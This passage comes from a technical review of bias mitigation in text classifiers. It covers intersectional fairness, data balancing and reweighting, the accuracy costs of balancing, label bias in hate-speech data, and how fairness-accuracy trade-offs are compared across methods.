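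On biographies of nurses and surgeons, where the only attributes were gender and the wealth of the person's country, limits for single attributes cut the worst gap from 35.0 points to 13.4. Both versions that included combinations reduced it less. Gains on single attributes may carry over to combined groups more easily when there are few combinations.

Lalor, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP*, tried to remove gender bias from language models and then tested them on ten tasks. For hate speech, BERT's largest gap from the overall true-positive rate was 4 points for gender, 11 for gender with one other attribute and 17 for gender with two others. Debiasing changed none of these figures. In predicting personality traits, the two-attribute gap fell from 11 points to 6 for "thinking" but rose from 20 to 23 for "perceiving". A model pretrained on gender-balanced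 text gave similar results on the four tasks where they tried it. The gender gap barely changed on most tasks, so there was little improvement that could extend to combined groups.

Aguirre and Dredze (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*. They trained one model to predict both the sentiment and the topic of online reviews, penalising unequal treatment by gender on one task and by age on the other. They measured unfairness as $\epsilon$, the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' rates of getting the same prediction for the same true label. Across the four combinations of gender and age, this ratio fell from 2.6 to 1.8 for sentiment and from 4.1 to 2.3 for topic, while F1 fell by less than half a point.

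The gain extended to dialect, which the penalty didn't cover. When they trained a tweet-sentiment classifier together with the review-sentiment task, and applied the penalty for gender and age only to the reviews, $\epsilon$ between AAE and SAE tweets fell from 0.33 to 0.23. Penalising the dialect difference directly lowered it only to 0.28. However, they didn't report results for the same pair of tasks without the penalty, so the second task alone may have helped.

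Research on language models shows both gains and losses. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models on 3,847 multiple-choice questions about gender, rewarding the unbiased answer, and then tested the models on other attributes. The table covers questions that don't give enough information, where the right answer is always some version of "unknown".

| Accuracy before → after (%) | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Physical appearance |
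| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 88.6 → 99.4 | 88.7 → 95.3 | 88.8 → 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 → 89.4 | 68.5 → 80.1 | 57.6 → 43.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.4 → 100 | 94.8 → 96.3 | 88.1 → 85.7 |

Gender training helped with race and hurt with physical appearance in all three models. Accuracy on race also rose when the question contained the answer, so the models had not simply learned to answer "unknown" every time. But the training and test questions had the same format, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format. The questions are also about people mentioned in a text, so the result may not apply to bias against the text's author.

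Reducing bias on one attribute often makes results worse on another. Paraschou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which making a model fairer for one attribute made it less fair for another in 57.5% of cases on average, and in up to 88.3%. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), efforts to reduce racial bias in language models lowered a combined score for language quality and lack of stereotypes by 1.7 points on race and 3.2 points on professions.

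The side effects depend on the method and on which attributes a developer combines. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) found that Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, which add synthetic training examples, had worse side effects on the untargeted attribute than five other methods, which kept the harm to 5% or less. *FairEnc* (2026) found that, in a model that detects the eye disease glaucoma, addressing gender and ethnicity together worked better than addressing each alone, but addressing race and language together worked worse. Balancing has a similar weakness when an unbalanced attribute also predicts the label, as with the green cross in the coloured-digit experiment.

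Narrowing gaps between groups can also make results worse for one of them. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested seven methods on 12 prediction tasks with two protected attributes each, using tabular data rather than text. It found a zero-sum pattern across the four combined groups, in which less privileged groups gained while more privileged ones lost.

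## What balancing costs in accuracy

Balancing often lowers a classifier's measured accuracy. Down-sampling lowered it by two to four points on Bios, and giving both dialects the same label mix lowered it by two or three on the Founta tweets, although reweighting raised accuracy on Moji's balanced test. Accuracy can fall because the developer discarded useful texts, or because the classifier stopped using a pattern that really did predict the label. It can also fall because the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels, in which case the classifier may have improved.

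### Discarded texts

Down-sampling and reweighting can aim at the same kind of balance, so comparing them shows roughly how much accuracy is lost by discarding texts. When Han and colleagues balanced Bios jointly, the classifier trained on a down-sampled set of 5,000 biographies was almost nine points less accurate than the one trained with reweighting. The two classifiers also had different training settings, so lost data may not explain the whole difference. A cleaner test is to train on a random sample the same size as the balanced set, because any accuracy lost compared with the full data is then due to size alone.

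Discarding texts to balance a dataset can reduce accuracy surprisingly little for the group that a classifier classifies least accurately. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared balancing with more complex methods on four datasets, two of them text. CivilComments contains forum comments labelled toxic or not, grouped by whether they mention an identity such as a gender, race or religion. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Its groups depend on whether the second sentence has a negation word such as "never", which makes a contradiction more likely.

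Based on the published counts, cutting every combination of label and group to the size of the smallest would leave about 51,000 of 269,000 comments and 9,000 of 206,000 sentence pairs. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination, averaged over five runs. Just Train Twice trains one classifier, then trains a second on data that repeats the examples the first got wrong. Throughout training, Group DRO shifts weight towards the combinations with the highest loss.

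| Method | CivilComments (%) | MultiNLI (%) | Average of four datasets (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 61.3 | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 67.8 | 67.5 | 74.1 |
| Joint balance, reweighted | 72.0 | 69.6 | 78.4 |
| Joint balance, down-sampled | 71.8 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 69.9 | 78.0 | 80.5 |

Both forms of balancing did about as well as group DRO on toxic comments, but group DRO was more than eight points ahead on MultiNLI. The researchers suggest that balancing was too drastic for MultiNLI, where only 7% of the pairs contain one of the negation words. The misleading pattern was therefore mild, and removing it completely meant training on a small part of the data.

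Reweighting is more sensitive than down-sampling to how the model is trained. A large network can eventually fit every training text almost perfectly, and the weights then have little effect because they multiply losses near zero. Reweighting works best when the developer stops training early or penalises large network weights. Without these measures, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 12 points with reweighting and 1.5 with down-sampling. Down-sampling was also about seven times as fast, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying it first.

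*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why discarding texts can help. It studies a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. When extreme values are common, a larger group has more of them, and they can shift the boundary in that group's favor. Cutting the groups to equal size removes this advantage.

The comparison covers only the worst group, so it doesn't show whether discarding texts lowers overall accuracy. Joint balance also raises the toxic share of the CivilComments training data from 11% to 50%, so the classifier would probably flag too many non-toxic comments.

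### Patterns that predict the label

In the example of 1,000 correctly labelled tweets, 160 of the 200 AAE tweets and 240 of the 800 SAE tweets were offensive. A classifier that uses only dialect can flag every AAE tweet and pass every SAE tweet, which gets 720 tweets right. If balancing removes the link between dialect and label, the best strategy on the original tweets is to pass everything, which gets 600 right. Using dialect therefore raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, but it also meant flagging all 40 AAE tweets that were not offensive.

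Whether those 12 points matter depends on where the developer will use the classifier. The loss is real if new tweets have the same link between dialect and offence as the training data. If the link arose because the tweets were collected by searching for swear words, it may not exist among ordinary tweets, and a test set collected the same way would exaggerate the loss from balancing.

Schrouff and colleagues measured this kind of loss on Amazon reviews. They trained BERT to predict from a review's text whether readers had rated it helpful. To create artificial groups, they changed common words such as "the" to "thexxxx" in some reviews and "theyyyy" in others, and made the ending correlate with helpfulness. They trained one classifier on jointly balanced data, in which the ending did not predict the rating. For comparison, they trained another on equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful reviews,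 in which the ending still predicted the rating.

| | Only labels balanced | Jointly balanced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on reviews like its own training data (%) | 65.8 | 57.4 |
| Accuracy when the ending is unrelated to the rating (%) | 55.8 | 58.3 |
| Worst-group accuracy, same unrelated test (%) | 9.2 | 39.9 |
| Equalised-odds gap, same unrelated test | 0.54 | 0.06 |

Balancing nearly closed the gap and greatly improved the worst group's accuracy. Schrouff and colleagues describe the fall from 65.8% to 57.4% as a high performance cost, but the two figures come from different test distributions. The classifier that scored 65.8% was tested on reviews whose word endings gave away part of the answer, while the one that scored 57.4% was tested on reviews whose endings gave no information. The 8.4-point difference therefore reflects both a change in the classifier and a change in the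 difficulty of the test.

The balanced classifier scored 2.5 points higher than the other on the test they shared, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that balancing made BERT worse at classifying the reviews themselves. However, neither classifier was good at this task. Guessing would be right about half the time with equally common labels, and even the balanced classifier did worse than that on its worst group.

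When the label follows from the text, as it does here and in hate-speech data, balancing can, according to the theory, produce a classifier that is fair but less accurate than it could be. For this case, Schrouff and colleagues recommend leaving the link in the data and penalising predictions that depend on the group. That penalty pushes predictions towards parity, so it works better for a misleading link, such as the word endings, than for a real difference between groups.

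### Test labels that repeat the bias

Suppose 30 of 100 texts are offensive, but annotators labelled 60 as offensive, including 30 harmless ones. A classifier that is right about every text disagrees with 30 labels, so its measured accuracy is 70%. A classifier that copies the annotators scores 100%, although it wrongly flags 30 of the 70 harmless texts.

| Classifier | Measured accuracy (%) | True accuracy (%) |
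| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies every wrong label | 100 | 70 |
| Avoids half of the mistakes | 85 | 85 |
| Right about every text | 70 | 100 |

Each labeling mistake that the classifier stops copying lowers its measured score by one point and raises its true accuracy by one point. Someone who sees only the measured score would conclude that making the classifier fairer makes it less accurate.

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that much of the literature overlooks how labels can record past unfairness. When they do, accuracy partly measures how well a classifier reproduces that unfairness. The trade-off is then partly between fairness and unfairness, which the paper calls tautological.

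Testing the argument requires data with two sets of labels, one biased and one unbiased. *ABCFair* (2024) uses such a dataset on school performance. The researchers trained classifiers on the biased labels, using several fairness methods at different strengths, and averaged the results of five runs. As fairness increased, accuracy fell when they tested on the biased labels but rose when they tested the same classifiers on the unbiased labels. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones, so a developer who ran only the usual test, on biased labels, would have picked the wrong method.

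Hate-speech datasets rarely have a second set of labels. Annotation bias in the test set could explain part of the accuracy drop on the Founta tweets, for instance, but the published figures don't show how much. Having speakers of African American English relabel a few hundred test tweets would give a better estimate, though they too may disagree about reclaimed slurs.

### When a fairness rule improves accuracy

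A fairness rule can also help a classifier ignore wrong labels. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this in *Recovering from Biased Data* for training under an equal-opportunity constraint, which requires equal true-positive rates across groups. Among all classifiers that meet this constraint on the biased training data, the learner picks the one with the fewest errors on that data. Under certain conditions, this classifier is also the best one on the true data.

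In hate-speech terms, with "neutral" as the advantaged label, they assume that:

- The best classifier labels the same share of each group's texts neutral and makes the same rate of errors in each, at random. The groups therefore have equal true base rates.
- The advantaged group's data is accurate, and only the disadvantaged group's data is distorted.
- The distortion is random. Every neutral text from the disadvantaged group has the same chance of going missing, and the same chance of getting the wrong label.
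- The learner has unlimited data and can tell which group a text comes from.

The disadvantaged group must also be small enough, and the labels predictable enough, for the other group's data to determine the result. These conditions hold, for example, if the disadvantaged group supplies at most a quarter of the texts and the best classifier mislabels fewer than a third of them.

The table shows which methods recover the best classifier. The last column covers a more general model, in which texts with either label can also go missing.

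| Method | Neutral texts missing | Neutral texts mislabelled | Both kinds of bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalised odds | Yes | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parity | No | No | No |

Equalised odds requires a classifier to have the same error rates for each group, as measured against the labels. If annotators have labelled harmless tweets in African American English (AAE) as offensive, this requirement rules out the best classifier. That classifier correctly treats those tweets as harmless, but each one counts as a missed offensive tweet, so it appears to miss more offensive tweets in AAE than in Standard American English.

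These results depend heavily on the mistakes being random. In the version of the 1,000-tweet example with 100 mislabelled AAE tweets, Blum and Stangl's reweighting gives AAE the same neutral share as SAE by counting the 40 AAE tweets labelled neutral as 373. Like the weights for conditional balance, this helps if the mistakes are random but not if all 100 tweets share a phrase that the annotators misunderstood. The equal-opportunity constraint also fails in that case, because a classifier that flags the phrase agrees with every training label and so has no true-positive gap on those labels for the constraint to correct.

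Reweighting can fail even when labelling mistakes are random, if missing data and wrong labels offset each other. Suppose 800 loan applicants come from a disadvantaged group and 200 of them are creditworthy. Two thirds of the other 600 are missing from the data, and lenders wrongly marked half of the creditworthy ones as bad risks. That leaves 100 people marked good and 300 marked bad. The good share is 25%, the same as the true share, so reweighting changes nothing. A classifier that rejects the whole group then makes as many errors on this data as a correct one, and with slightly more mislabelling it would make fewer.

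A search for swear words mostly leaves out harmless tweets, so it is unlikely to hide mislabelling in this way. But it also distorts the SAE tweets, which violates the assumption that one group's data is accurate.

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) assumes that whoever assigned the labels was biased but otherwise tried to be accurate. It proves that, in this case, suitable weights on the training examples can make training on the biased labels equivalent to training on the correct ones. *How to be fair?* (2024) shows that data can sometimes count against label bias as an explanation. If both groups deserved the good label equally often and label bias distorted the data, the observed data must meet certain conditions. One of the paper's example datasets probably fails them, while another is consistent with them.

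More recent experiments suggest that wrong labels are a bigger problem than small groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, which harmed fairness much more than removing members of the group did. When a fifth of those labels were wrong, leaving the whole group out of training was fairer than including it. Demographic balance instead gives all of a small group's texts more weight, including the mislabelled ones.

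### Comparing trade-offs

Most fairness methods have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, such as the strength of a penalty or how far to balance the data. Researchers can draw a trade-off curve by trying many settings, plotting accuracy against fairness and keeping only the points that no other setting beats on both. A method whose curve is higher everywhere is better, but curves often cross. In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) found that the curves of adversarial methods crossed on Bios, so they could not tell from the plot which method was best overall.

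A common alternative is to set a minimum accuracy and pick the fairest classifier above it. In the earlier Bios experiment, Han and colleagues set that minimum at 73.7% on the validation data for reweighting. This rule allowed them to give up eight or nine points of accuracy for even a slight gain in fairness, which may explain some of the accuracy that reweighting appeared to lose on Bios.

The same researchers' combined score, the distance from the best attainable point, takes three steps to calculate. They convert the gap into a fairness score by subtracting it from 100, divide accuracy and fairness by the best value that any compared method reached, and measure the distance to the point where both ratios are 1. For the reweighted classifier on Moji, accuracy was 74.0% and the gap was 21.5 points, so fairness was 78.5. The best values in the comparison were 74.9 and 92.9, from two different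 methods:

$$\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{74.0}{74.9}\right)^2+\left(1-\frac{78.5}{92.9}\right)^2}=\sqrt{0.012^2+0.155^2}\approx 0.155$$

Nearly all of this distance comes from the remaining gap. The best point depends on which methods are in the comparison, so distances from different tables are not comparable. The down-sampled Bios classifier has a distance of 0.043 in one of the paper's tables and 0.057 in another, although its accuracy and gap are the same in both. The distance is larger in the second table because that table includes fairer methods. The formula also weights accuracy and fairness equally, which may not suit a developer's purpose.

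The choice of threshold can change which method scores best. *Fair Enough* compares nullspace projection with three forms of adversarial training on Bios, using four groups defined by gender and economic status. The researchers used each of seven rules to choose one classifier per method, then calculated how far each chosen classifier was from perfect accuracy and fairness.

When the rule allowed a loss of up to five points of accuracy, adversarial training with several adversaries performed best, with a distance of 0.404 against 0.412 for standard adversarial training. When the rule allowed ten points, standard adversarial training performed best. The distance for the version with several adversaries rose to 0.419 because the looser rule selected a fairer classifier that lost too much accuracy. Each of the four methods performed best under at least one rule. The researchers propose comparing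 the area under the whole curve instead, which put the version with several adversaries slightly ahead.

The data used to choose settings also needs group labels. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose classifiers by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A good balancing method can therefore look poor if the developer chooses the final classifier by average accuracy.

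*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) reports 45,079 experiments comparing methods that change the training objective. The experiments did not include balancing, but one of the datasets contains online comments labelled for toxicity and for the gender and race of the people mentioned. An ordinary classifier got 68.1% of these comments right. Its parity gap was 8.2 points for gender and 4.6 for race, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 2.3 points over ten runs. With so much variation, a method that has no effect could easily appear to reduce the gap in a single run.

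The three methods tested on the comments generally improved fairness but reduced accuracy. The trade-off was hard to control because stronger settings changed the ratio between the groups' flag rates without reliably changing the difference. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy can mislead when labels are biased, so they also report AUC and average precision. But those measures rely on the same labels, so a classifier that copied the annotators' mistakes would also score better on them.
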